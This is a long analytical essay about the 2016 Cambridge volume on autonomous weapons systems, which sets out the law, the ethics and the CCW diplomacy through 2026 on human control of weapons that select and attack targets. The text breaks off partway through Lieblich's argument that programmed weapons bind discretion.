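# Autonomous Weapons Systems: Law, Ethics, Policy (2016), edited by Bhuta, Beck, Geiß, Liu and Kreß

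## The book and the debate it entered

*Autonomous Weapons Systems: Law, Ethics, Policy* is a collection of fifteen chapters about weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Legal scholars Nehal Bhuta, Susanne Beck, Robin Geiß, Hin-Yan Liu and Claus Kreß edited it, and Cambridge University Press published it in 2016. The chapters are mostly about how much control people must keep over an autonomous weapons system (AWS), whether an army can use one lawfully, and whom to hold responsible if it kills people it should not have.

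The book grew out of a workshop at the European University Institute, outside Florence, on 24 and 25 April 2014. Less than three weeks later, diplomats in Geneva held their first meeting on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that bans or restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. They met again in April 2015 and April 2016. The book was written while governments still disagreed about what they were meeting to discuss, and it came out online on 5 August 2016. That December, the member states replaced the informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that ten years later the states had agreed to more talks but no firm limits.

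| Part | Chapters | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| I. Introduction | 1 Heyns | What do these weapons mean for a dignified life and death? |
| II. Autonomy and human cognition | 2 Sharkey; 3 Sartor and Omicini; 4 Suchman and Weber | What is autonomy in a machine, and how can a person supervise a weapon? |
| III. Human dignity | 5 Birnbacher; 6 Tamburrini | Do the weapons threaten dignity? Which moral reasons could support a ban? |
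| IV. Risk, transparency, compliance | 7 Kalmanovitz; 8 Knuckey; 9 Saxon; 10 Corn | Who is liable when one side runs no risk? What should states disclose? What does US policy require? |
| V. Collective responsibility | 11 Lieblich and Benvenisti; 12 Bhuta and Pantazopoulos | Must attackers exercise discretion? How should international law regulate the risk? |
| VI. Individual responsibility | 13 Jain; 14 Liu | Which person answers for the harm, and in what sense? |
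| VII. Conclusion | 15 Bhuta, Beck and Geiß | What remains open? |

### The rules at issue

Nearly everyone in this debate starts from international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Suppose an army truck full of artillery shells stops beside a village market, and the other side wants to destroy the truck.

The rule of distinction allows the attacker to aim at the truck, which is a military objective, but not at the stallholders. By extension, nobody may use a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) explains. Proportionality requires the attacker to compare the expected civilian harm with the expected military advantage, and to call off the strike if the harm would be excessive. If the blast would probably kill thirty shoppers and the truck holds a dozen shells, that looks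 like an easy case, but most cases are harder. Precautions are the feasible steps that spare civilians, such as checking that the truck still carries shells, choosing a smaller warhead, or waiting for the market to close.

All of this depends on facts about one place at one time, which is why people doubt that software could manage it. The remaining rule, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, applies years earlier. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to check whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Eleven states, including the United States and Russia, described their review procedures at the April 2016 meeting, many for the first time, according to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016), a participant's account. Gilles Giacca of the International Committee of the Red Cross told the delegates that such reviews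 could not settle the matter, because so much depends on when and where a commander uses the weapon. A system that is harmless to civilians in mid-ocean could do them great harm beside the market.

### The texts that came first

Two documents opened the public argument in November 2012. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, called in *Losing Humanity* for a treaty banning "fully autonomous" weapons before anyone built them. The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, a policy for developing autonomy in weapons under "appropriate levels of human judgment". Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, compare the two to ships passing in the night. The Pentagon's officials were writing about current engineering and how to keep it from going wrong, while Human Rights Watch was predicting that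 no machine, however advanced, could ever comply with international humanitarian law.

Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, brought the subject to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 with a report that asked states for a moratorium. Almost two dozen states spoke in the debate that May. Heyns later wrote the book's opening chapter.

The lawyers who replied to Human Rights Watch thought a ban unnecessary. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), both then at the US Naval War College, separate the question of whether a weapon is unlawful in itself from whether a particular use of it is unlawful, which campaigners tended to conflate. Some conceivable autonomous weapons would be unlawful in themselves under existing law. Others would be lawful, though a commander could use them unlawfully, as with a rifle. They argue that a ban would prohibit both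 kinds, and might rule out weapons that harm fewer civilians than today's do. Anderson and Waxman, who had published their first reply in December 2012, add that the rules of targeting already bind every weapon, and that special treaties for particular weapons are the exception.

Schmitt and Thurnher also explain why armies would want such weapons. By one estimate, flying a single remotely piloted Predator took at least fifty-five people. An enemy can jam the link between aircraft and pilot, and combat may become too fast for a person to follow.

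As an answer to the claim that machines will *never* comply with IHL, this reply seems right to methodical doubters, because nobody in 2012 could have known that. But the hope that autonomous weapons would reduce civilian deaths was also a forecast, and Schmitt and Thurnher themselves described the weapons as not having "left the drawing board". *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* reports the same stalemate in Geneva, where neither camp could prove anything about systems that both considered imaginary.

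### What the collection added

By 2014, the debate was largely about whether to ban autonomous weapons or rely on existing law, and most of those debating it were lawyers or campaigners. Law still dominates the Cambridge book, where fourteen of the twenty-one listed contributors are lawyers or legal researchers. The other seven are two philosophers, two computer scientists, a political scientist, an anthropologist of technology and a sociologist of media.

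Those seven matter most in the early chapters. Schmitt and Thurnher took the Pentagon's definition and moved on to the law, but Bhuta and colleagues put three chapters on autonomy and human supervision before any chapter on legal compliance. They gave those chapters to people who study machines and their users: Noel Sharkey from artificial intelligence, Andrea Omicini from computer engineering (with Giovanni Sartor, who works on law and computing), and Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber from the social study of technology. That order makes sense because a rule requiring a human supervisor does little good if people supervise machines badly, and lawyers have no special way of finding out whether they do.

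Philosophers wrote both chapters in the part on dignity. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* criticizes the ethics panel at the April 2016 meeting for having none, and says the discussion there returned to law.

The editors included contributors with opposing views. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti say in their chapter's title that AWS "are unlawful", while Geoffrey Corn, in his, treats taking "the man out of the loop" as inevitable. None of the contributors came from a weapons manufacturer. All of them had a university post or were studying for a doctorate. Heyns also had a role at the UN, and Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

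At least four of them addressed the CCW meeting of 11–15 April 2016, four months before publication:

- Neha Jain and Lucy Suchman, whom Wareham (2016), in *Report on Activities*, lists among the thirty-four invited experts
- Christof Heyns, who objected that killing by machine reduces people to objects
- Robin Geiß, who spoke on managing risk and on state responsibility

Jain answered the complaint that autonomous weapons are unpredictable by saying there that "every human is a wild card", because armies accept unpredictability whenever they deploy a soldier. Delegates from more than ninety states could hear these arguments, but their attendance doesn't show whether any government changed its position as a result. John Danaher (2017) reviewed the book for *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*, and Ulrike Franke (2018) reviewed it for *Politics and the Life Sciences*.

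### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon's 2012 directive defined a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it could "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. The definition expressly included systems that an operator could override. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, counted a weapon with a human supervisor as fully autonomous only if the supervision was so limited that the supervisor could not override the weapon in practice.

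Even the word "select" is hard to apply. A landmine goes off without an operator, but Anderson and Waxman argue that it isn't autonomous, because selecting means choosing among targets and a mine merely reacts to pressure. They also doubt that a sharp line exists. A machine might alert a person who then fires, fire unless a person objects, or fire alone but pause for human instructions when it detects civilians. Engineers can move a weapon along this scale one function at a time.

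Some governments have proposed much narrower definitions. In 2016 French diplomats limited the term to mobile, self-learning systems with no link to the chain of command, then argued that no army would want one. According to Scientific American, British officials have required a machine "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and Chinese officials one that learns and expands its abilities beyond human expectations. The Swiss delegation wanted a broader definition, covering any system that partly or wholly replaces a human in tasks that IHL governs. A 2022 analysis found at least a dozen competing definitions. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the expert group has still not formally adopted one, and its working description leaves out software that only advises people on targets.

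A government that defines an autonomous weapon as something nobody would build can call a ban premature, as France did, or accept one without giving anything up, because the definition excludes every weapon its forces already own.

### Did the weapons exist?

The publisher's cover text describes autonomous weapons systems as "a phenomenon which does not yet exist". This was the common view, and Wareham names sixteen states that affirmed it in April 2016, including the United States, Russia, Israel and the United Kingdom. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, more carefully wrote that the weapons "do not generally exist today".

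The care was justified, because weapons that could engage targets on their own were already in use. American forces had for years operated Aegis at sea and Patriot on land, both of which can engage incoming missiles under human supervision. Israel had Iron Dome. The Phalanx gun on warships fires automatically at objects that match a programmed speed and altitude. More than thirty countries used human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend ships, vehicles and bases, according to the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017). The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, is a flying munition that finds and attacks radar transmitters on its own. It is harder to set aside than the defensive systems, which mostly shoot at other machines.

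So the cover text was wrong by its own wording, which includes the capacity to select targets and release weapons without further human intervention. It was right under the French definition, and also about the kind of machine that most of the legal argument concerned, one that could tell civilians from fighters or estimate collateral damage as part of its own targeting. Anderson and Waxman wrote in 2017 that research toward such a machine was still theoretical.

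Reports from 2026 describe something in between. InternetUA (2026), in *Без втручання людей*, reports that in January a small drone over a snowy Swedish test range detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. A pilot stood by with a working link and did not intervene. People had set the limits of the mission, and Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, stresses its reliance on a map that humans had drawn. No civilians were present at the demonstration, so the software did not have to distinguish them from targets.

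The other case is from the war in Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the findings of Ukrainian officers and of specialists who examined the wreckage. Staples (2026) adds in *The AI drone that killed on its own* that they found no antenna, only an Nvidia minicomputer of a kind that hobbyists buy for a few hundred dollars. Operators had sent the drone to the station, where onboard software picked out propane tanks, which its makers had trained it to recognise. The drone missed them and hit a wall. Many outlets carried the story, but all were repeating a single *New York Times* investigation, and the technical evidence comes from one side in the war. The incident is evidence of use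 in combat, but because the drone was experimental, it is little guide to how many such weapons Russia has.

The drone is probably an AWS under the directive's definition, because nobody could intervene after launch and the software chose the object to hit. A Russian lawyer could argue that the operators had already selected a specific group of targets, the tanks at that station, which would make the drone "semi-autonomous" in the Pentagon's terms. It meets the French definition only in part, because its link to its operators is severed but it cannot learn by itself.

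### Arguing about the future

In the closing chapter, *Present futures*, Bhuta, Beck and Geiß (2016) acknowledge that their subject is partly imaginary. They argue that nobody can debate a future weapon without first picturing it, and that the picture influences what people fund, build or forbid by making one future look frightening and another comfortable. They draw on the historian Jenny Andersson, who called the forecasting of the 1960s a kind of "world-making". They also repeat a warning that a vivid picture can draw attention away from other possibilities. They think that a dispute over what machines will do is always partly a dispute over what, if anything, only humans can do.

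This describes both camps in the early debate well. Human Rights Watch put "killer robots" in the title of its report and modelled its campaign on the one against landmines. Schmitt and Thurnher pictured a battlefield on which any force without full autonomy loses the initiative, and a planner who believes them will start building autonomous weapons. It is harder to show that such pictures caused any particular weapon to be built. Jamming and cheap chips may be enough to explain why someone would build a drone without an antenna. Later scholars have nonetheless taken up the theme. In their introduction to *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Bareis and Bächle describe a debate that mediates between fact and fiction.

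The warning about attention seems more justified now. Russell, who addressed the CCW meeting in 2015, came to see the early focus on machines accidentally hitting civilians as a strategic mistake. Delegates spent years discussing self-learning systems that no general would want. Schmitt and Thurnher did raise the subject of cheap weapons in a 2013 footnote. They mentioned that Hezbollah had reportedly flown makeshift armed drones against Israel in 2006, and worried about how easily such groups might obtain autonomous ones.

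## What human control of a weapon requires

While most of the debate over definitions concerned what a machine can do, Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, starts with the person who supervises it. Sharkey proposes replacing the division between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons with a scale of human control, based on what psychologists know about how people make decisions. An army using this scale would have to state what part a person plays in each attack, which would make it easier to see who is responsible.

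### How people supervise machines

Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, distinguishes automatic from deliberate reasoning. People reason automatically when they ride a bicycle and deliberately when they weigh a diplomatic decision. Deliberate reasoning uses attention and memory, so stress or a deadline easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning always starts first, and a person can override it only with enough attention to spare.

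Sharkey worries about four habits of automatic reasoning. People reasoning this way settle ambiguous cases without noticing any doubt. They invent causes and intentions, so an operator who sees people loading rakes onto a truck may believe they are loading rifles. They tend to accept suggestions and then look for confirmation, which psychologists call automation bias when the suggestion comes from a computer. They also ignore whatever is out of view, so an operator may mistake a man firing a rifle for a fighter when the camera doesn't show the wolf hunting his goats.

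The paper's experimental evidence comes from a 2006 study by M. L. Cummings of an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. The computer recommended an action and the operator had to approve it. When the recommendation was wrong, the operators' accuracy fell significantly. This is good evidence that approval is a weak check on a faulty machine, but weaker evidence that people would make fewer mistakes overall if they chose targets themselves, because that also depends on how often the machine is wrong. Someone who favours autonomy could read the same experiment as a reason to spend money on better software.

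### One truck at five levels

In the earlier example of the army truck beside the village market, suppose that soldiers unloaded the shells during the night and villagers are now filling the truck with rakes. The attackers don't know this yet. The table applies Sharkey's five levels to this case, using invented times.

| Level of control | What happens | What the operator knows | Time to decide | Sharkey's verdict |
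|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A human deliberates, then attacks | An officer studies the market on live video | The scene, and how it has changed since planning | Twenty minutes | Ideal |
| 2. A program lists targets and a human chooses | Software offers this truck and two others | The list, and anything the officer looks up | Five minutes | Acceptable if the officer really deliberates |
| 3. A program selects and a human must approve | Software proposes this truck | Mostly the program's own evidence | One minute | Unacceptable |
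| 4. A program selects and a human may veto | Software will fire unless the officer stops it | A marked image and a countdown | Ten seconds | Unacceptable |
| 5. A program selects and attacks alone | A drone finds the truck and strikes | Only what people knew at launch | None | Unacceptable |

At level 1, the officer has a fair chance of noticing that the people around the truck are not soldiers. At level 2, the officer still chooses, but if the software ranks the three trucks, a busy officer will tend to take the first. At level 3, the operator has to find out whether the program is wrong rather than what is there, and has little to go on besides the program's evidence, in which the rakes look like rifles. A hurried operator has only nominal control at this level, able to refuse but with no real chance of knowing when to do so.

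At Level 4, the attack goes ahead unless a human supervisor vetoes it in time. Sharkey objects that this undermines the presumptions in IHL that protect civilians, because a supervisor's doubt no longer prevents an attack unless they act on it before the time runs out. The paper's example is the US Army's Patriot system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war in 2003, killing three airmen. The incidents fit Sharkey's argument, but two shootdowns are too few to establish how often supervisors with a veto catch errors.

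The flat rejection of level 3 seems too strict. An operator with twenty minutes and a second camera could do better there than a tired officer skimming a ranked list at level 2. Sharkey's paper ends with five conditions that handle such cases better than the levels do. The commander or operator should:

- know the target area and its context fully when the attack begins
- be able to notice and respond to changes since the planning
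- take an active mental part in the attack
- have time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm
- be able to suspend or abort the attack quickly

Read literally, though, the conditions would rule out much of ordinary warfare. A fighter pilot on a pre-planned mission often checks that the weapons have the right coordinates and then releases them, relying on officers elsewhere to have picked a lawful target. Sharkey's wording, "a commander or operator", could include those officers, but they may be hours away from the attack.

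### Control as a property of the arrangement

Suchman and Weber (2016) argue in *Human-machine autonomies* that autonomy lies in arrangements of people and machines, whereas most of the debate had looked for it in one or the other. Suchman makes the same point in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), a briefing paper for diplomats at that April's CCW meeting, writing that each configuration of people and technologies makes some actions possible and rules out others. The officer watching the market has more control with a colleague to consult and permission to wait. If a new commander takes both away, the officer has less control even though the software is unchanged.

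Suchman also doubts that a machine could take over the officer's part. Rules never describe every situation, so soldiers must judge whether a rule was meant for the case in front of them. This takes situational awareness, the military term for understanding one's surroundings, including their politics and culture. IHL depends on this awareness. For example, Additional Protocol I defines a civilian essentially as a person who is not a combatant. Soldiers can apply this definition, but Suchman argues that no programmer can turn it into a recognition algorithm, because a program needs its conditions spelled out beforehand.

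The claim about programming is now dated, because engineers train a model on examples instead of writing out the features of a target. Suchman anticipated this in a footnote, replying that learning systems still depend on data in specified formats. That limit is less convincing now that a single model can take in video, speech and text. A second argument in the paper, from David Parnas, a computer scientist who criticised the US Strategic Defense Initiative in the 1980s, has held up better. Testers can check that software meets its specification, but they can't establish by simulation that the specification will suit the conditions in which the software is used. In war, the enemy also works hard to create conditions that the specification doesn't suit.

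Suchman distinguishes weapons by whether their design requires human control. A weapon either meets this test or doesn't, whereas Sharkey's scale has degrees. But both worry about how little time people may have to exercise control. Suchman warns that automation can make control impossible as well as bypass it, because each faster system leaves people less time to assess what is happening.

### Speed and the American standard

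Dan Saxon, a lawyer who wrote the book's chapter on the US policy, takes the argument about speed furthest. In his doctoral thesis from the same year, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Saxon (2016) finds that familiar labels such as "man in the loop" are a poor guide to what the person does. For example, the pilot is nominally in full control of both the F-16 and the newer F-35. An F-16 pilot has to interpret readings from several sensors to judge whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, while the F-35 combines the readings and presents the pilot with the result. "Whether it's correct or not, I don't know," a Dutch air force colonel told Saxon, adding that at least it saved time.

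Schmitt and Thurnher argued that humans are never really out of the loop, since they decide when and where to deploy a weapon and what limits to program into it. Saxon answers that if a weapon reacts too fast for anyone to intervene, its operators are in effect out of the loop. The last human decision about the Israeli Harpy is whether to launch it, and no person judges the particular radar it hits. Swarms, in which many small weapons coordinate among themselves, will reduce human control further.

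Saxon's remedy is for designers to slow weapons down to a speed at which people can still reason and apply the law. Armies will resist this because, as Saxon himself argues, each expects its rivals to build faster weapons and does not want to fall behind.

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09 differs from meaningful human control in two ways. First, an officer can exercise judgment once, before launch, and then have no further influence on the weapon, whereas control implies some influence over what happens next. Second, "appropriate" sets no minimum, so the Pentagon decides how much judgment each weapon needs, and it may decide that some weapons need none after activation.

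Meaningful human control is supposed to set a minimum. Suchman's briefing paper explains that "meaningful" is there to exclude token supervision, and quotes a 2015 working paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre that breaks the idea into parts. Operators must make informed and conscious decisions, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the attack is lawful. Engineers must have tested the weapon properly, and the operators must have had proper training. Saxon includes meaningful human control among the "problematic, semantic" standards that seem to have little influence on how engineers design some of these weapons.

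The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept the phrase about judgment. The 2023 version requires senior officials to approve most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, before formal development and again before deployment. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases from sudden attack are exempt if they fire only at objects, and the deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. The directive has never required a person to approve each target. Nehal Bhuta, the book's lead editor, told Nature in October 2025 that the American framework had been relatively risk-averse. In Fleming (2025), *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, he adds that the current administration rejects constraints it considers unnecessary.

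### Is "meaningful" too vague to regulate with?

Critics of meaningful human control say that nobody knows what it requires. Chinese diplomats told the CCW talks in 2018 that the concept was "rather general" and needed more work. They reasonably made the same complaint about the American phrase "human judgment", which is at least as vague. Vagueness has also helped the idea spread, because governments that couldn't agree on what an autonomous weapon is could all agree that people should control it, even though each understood control differently.

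In their 2019 report *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini try to set rules for human control. Tamburrini also wrote the book's chapter on the moral reasons for banning autonomous weapons. They say human control should ensure that a person catches errors that would lead to unlawful attacks, remains answerable for the attack, and makes the decisions about life and death. They then argue that no single formula can secure all three for every weapon.

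The Dutch government held that humans exercise control over a weapon when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini find this too permissive, because a market can fill with people after the planning is done. Requiring a human decision before every shot would be too restrictive, because it would prohibit ship defences like Phalanx, which hardly anyone objects to.

Their solution uses a slightly modified version of Sharkey's five levels of human control. Levels 1 and 2 are the default for all weapons, and level 5 is never acceptable. States may agree on exceptions to the default, each written as a conditional rule about the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works. If a system only shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship, a human veto (level 4) may be enough. If the target is a fixed military one that planners have already identified and mapped, human approval (level 3) may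 be enough. Loitering, swarming and learned behaviour all call for stricter human control.

Under this scheme, a person must choose the truck by the market as a target, because it is a target of opportunity among civilians. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia would also fail to meet the scheme's requirements, since it picked out the propane tanks at level 5. The Dutch approach might allow that attack, because people had chosen the petrol station in advance. The two versions of human control can therefore lead to different judgments about an actual attack, so it matters which one a treaty adopts.

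The charge of vagueness therefore has an answer, at least in principle, but the answer has drawbacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini allow exceptions at levels 3 and 4, where Sharkey considers automation bias worst, and rely on training and on software that can explain its suggestions to keep the operator alert. Their exceptions also need international agreement for each weapon.

Armed forces sometimes have their own reasons for wanting a person to choose the target. An early version of the British Brimstone missile could only search for targets by itself, which the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not permit. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modified version that let a person select the target with a laser.

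### From principle to negotiating text

In August 2018 the CCW's expert group adopted a principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. All five permanent members of the Security Council accepted that people should stay involved in some way. Progress was slow after that. The group later received a mandate to work out, by consensus, the elements of "an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as SIPRI describes it. Any one state could therefore block a result, and states had not agreed whether the instrument would be legally binding.

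Frustrated governments also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by a two-thirds majority. A first resolution in 2023 asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and a second in 2024 asked for consultations in New York. In October 2026, 163 states voted for another resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

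The expert group finally agreed on a text in September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries accepted it and that it defines the weapons, which no earlier agreed text had done. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) calls the group's report heavily watered down.

An earlier draft left out software that only advises people on targets, of the kind Israel has reportedly used in Gaza, according to SIPRI. Such software belongs at Sharkey's levels 2 and 3. If the gap remains, a treaty could regulate a drone that attacks on its own without covering an operator who approves a machine's suggestions all day, the case that the psychology of automation bias best describes.

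The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross still used the older formula, urging states to "preserve meaningful human control" in the title of its statement from the third day, *Autonomous weapons* (2026). By mid-week 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

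Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the text weakened over the week. Early on, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. By Thursday evening, square brackets marked every operative part as disputed. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, and overnight it became "an instrument". At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft still committed states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". The Russian delegation reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three the states had dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports the chair's announcement that 128 states would spend the next two years drafting it. The drafters must still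 decide whether it will be binding and whether it will say how much control a person must have.

In the Nature interview, Bhuta opposed a ban, arguing that some states would reject it and that changing technology would soon make it ineffective. He preferred regulation, partly because operators may not know when to ignore a machine's recommendation. He had expected states to recognise a common interest in regulation.

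His point about technology is a good argument for rules about human control, which don't go out of date whenever target recognition improves. His point about consent helps his case less, because regulation needs consent as much as a ban does, and in Geneva Russia objected to restrictions as well as prohibitions. Supporters of a treaty could now go to the General Assembly, where neither Russia nor the United States has a veto. But SIPRI's researchers warn that an agreement without the large military powers would achieve little, and a majority vote can't make those powers join.

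## Whether autonomous weapons can be lawful

Until states agree on a treaty, existing law determines which autonomous weapons an army may use, and the book's contributors disagree about what that law allows. Geoffrey Corn argues in his chapter that an autonomous weapon would be lawful if its makers could show that it obeys the law of war more reliably than a well-trained soldier. Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, argue that such a weapon would be unlawful however few mistakes it made.

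### Soldiers as autonomous weapons

Corn points out that armies already use autonomous weapons systems in the form of soldiers, who act on their own judgment. Training cannot guarantee that they will always act lawfully. Corn's example is Robert Bales, the US Army staff sergeant who carried out a massacre in Kandahar in 2012. Armies may still deploy soldiers because there is good reason to expect that those under a responsible commander will comply with the law. In Corn's view, a machine needs to meet the same kind of test, which requires confidence that it will comply, not certainty.

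How much a weapon must be able to recognise depends on where a military uses it. Corn compares the anti-personnel mine with the Phalanx gun on warships. Neither can tell a civilian from a combatant. A mine may kill anyone who steps on it, and many states have banned mines for that reason. Phalanx has not met the same opposition, because almost nothing except an attacking missile flies low and fast towards a warship at sea. If a military mounted the same gun beside a civilian airfield, it could no longer rely on the setting to keep civilians safe.

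This is a good answer to the view that all autonomous weapons are unlawful by nature. It helps less with the weapons that most worry Corn's opponents, which would search for human targets in towns. The setting does little to protect civilians there, so confidence that the weapon will comply with the law has to come from the machine itself.

### Proving it before the battle

Commanders influence their soldiers through training, discipline and example, but they can't influence an autonomous weapon this way. Corn compares the weapon to a replacement soldier who goes into combat straight from basic training, except that even this soldier starts to absorb the unit's habits on arrival. The commander can choose when to launch the weapon but has to trust its judgment. Corn therefore argues that the decisive legal check should take place while a state is developing and buying the weapon, rather than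 on the battlefield.

Corn proposes three safeguards for that period. The armed forces must define the weapon's task and purpose, such as finding and suppressing enemy air defences, so that reviewers know what to test and commanders know what not to use it for. The government must set national standards of compliance that every weapon has to meet before entering service. Lawyers who thoroughly understand the software must then carry out the Article 36 review. Corn admits that very few states have a robust review programme. Corn would also make the officials who approve a weapon criminally liable for its foreseeable failures.

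Corn argues that the standards should demand more confidence in a machine than in a soldier, because experts can inspect software, while a soldier's defects may stay hidden until the soldier commits a crime. The commander will also have no chance to correct the machine later. Corn also writes that there is "no reason to demand more" of an autonomous weapon than of a soldier. The two claims are compatible if both must follow the same rules in combat, but the machine needs stronger proof beforehand that it will.

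It is doubtful that anyone can supply that proof. Corn says that a state must not field a weapon it cannot validate, but he doesn't specify how to validate one. He expects experts to "debug" the weapon's artificial intelligence, which suits hand-written code better than a network trained on examples, whose mistakes engineers mostly discover by testing. To be 95% confident that a weapon wrongly attacks fewer than one civilian truck in a thousand, a state would need about 3,000 independent trials without an error. The trials would also have to resemble the coming war, and Parnas's doubts about simulation apply here too. To show that the weapon makes fewer errors than soldiers, the state would need an error rate for soldiers on the same task, which Corn doesn't give.

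In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and controls anger and fear. Decades of psychological research suggest that real people do none of this reliably, least of all in combat. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with IHL better than soldiers ever have.

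Psychological evidence of human error is a fair reply to anyone who treats human judgment as the gold standard, but it can't show that any particular machine does better. Humans and machines also fail differently, since an exhausted soldier may misread one scene, while a fault in a weapon's software is present in every copy.

### Whether the rule binds weapons or people

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2026), Wood requires less of the machine than Corn does. Wood argues that the rule of distinction governs attacks, and that only people attack. A bomb cannot distinguish anything, yet dropping one on a military objective is lawful. Officers therefore need to know whether a weapon is predictable enough for a particular mission.

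Wood imagines an enemy command centre with five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries, and supposes that destroying it would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone inside. An autonomous drone would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes misidentifies a mop as a rifle or a telephone receiver as a pistol. Wood concludes that the attacker *must* use the drone, since the duty of precautions requires the less harmful means.

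Critics could object that the bomb kills the cleaners incidentally, while the drone aims at them. Wood answers that the drone merely executes a process, and that the only attacker is the officer, who is attacking a command centre. This answer is persuasive for one building whose occupants would otherwise all die, but less so for a drone that searches a whole town, because the officer who launches it may have no specific objective in mind. The example also assumes that the officer knows how often the drone makes mistakes, a figure Corn's reviewers would struggle to produce.

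Wood is more convincing on surrender. The law protects soldiers who *clearly express* an intention to surrender, for instance by dropping their weapons and raising their hands, and software can recognise that even if, as critics say, it cannot read intentions. In civil wars, where fighters often look like civilians, Wood would have the weapon hold fire until a person takes a direct part in the fighting. Wood concedes that a machine may miss some kinds of participation, such as acting as a lookout or phoning in the position for a mortar strike, though it would then at least err on the side of sparing people.

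### Unlawful even if accurate

Another essay, *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, argues that fully autonomous weapons are inherently unlawful. Lieblich and Benvenisti reach a similar conclusion through an unusual route, administrative law, which governs how officials use their power over individuals. Lieblich and Benvenisti (2014) had outlined the argument in a working paper, *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Lieblich (2016) sets out its steps in the text of his April 2016 talk to the CCW meeting, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*.

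The argument starts from the claim that modern war is a form of government. The Lieber Code, the US Army's rules of 1863, treated enemy citizens as part of the enemy and therefore subject to the hardships of war. Lieblich thinks this view was perhaps sustainable when most wars were between states of similar strength. Today, advanced armies mostly fight armed groups in failing states, where no accountable government protects the civilians. An army that has power over those civilians owes them some of the duties that officials owe to anyone under their power.

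That describes the wars of 2016 better than the war in Ukraine, which is between two functioning states and has become a testing ground for autonomous weapons. Lieblich's second argument, which applies to any war, is that a state may not treat enemy civilians below a minimum standard, in ways it would never treat its own. European law already gave people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. The argument is awkward for governments, but applied strictly it would rule out much of ordinary warfare. The rule of proportionality lets an army kill some enemy villagers to destroy a truck of shells, and few governments would accept that in their own villages.

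The next step in the argument is that officials must exercise discretion by considering each case on its facts, without binding themselves to a fixed rule in advance. A housing officer who must assess each applicant's need, for example, may not decide beforehand to refuse everyone from one street. Lieblich defends this duty on the grounds that it shows respect for the individual and, because nobody can foresee every case, leads to better decisions in the long run. Lieblich connects it to Additional Protocol I, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and argues that the duty lasts until the moment before someone pulls the trigger. The Protocol's wording doesn't settle this, and Wood relies on the same article to argue for whichever weapon kills fewer civilians.

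Finally, Lieblich argues that a programmed weapon has only bound discretion. Suppose its program is to attack any army truck within ten kilometres. The program has settled the fate of the truck beside the market before the truck even stops there. Lieblich answers several objections:

- The programmers used their judgment, but they used it too early, before the facts of the case existed.
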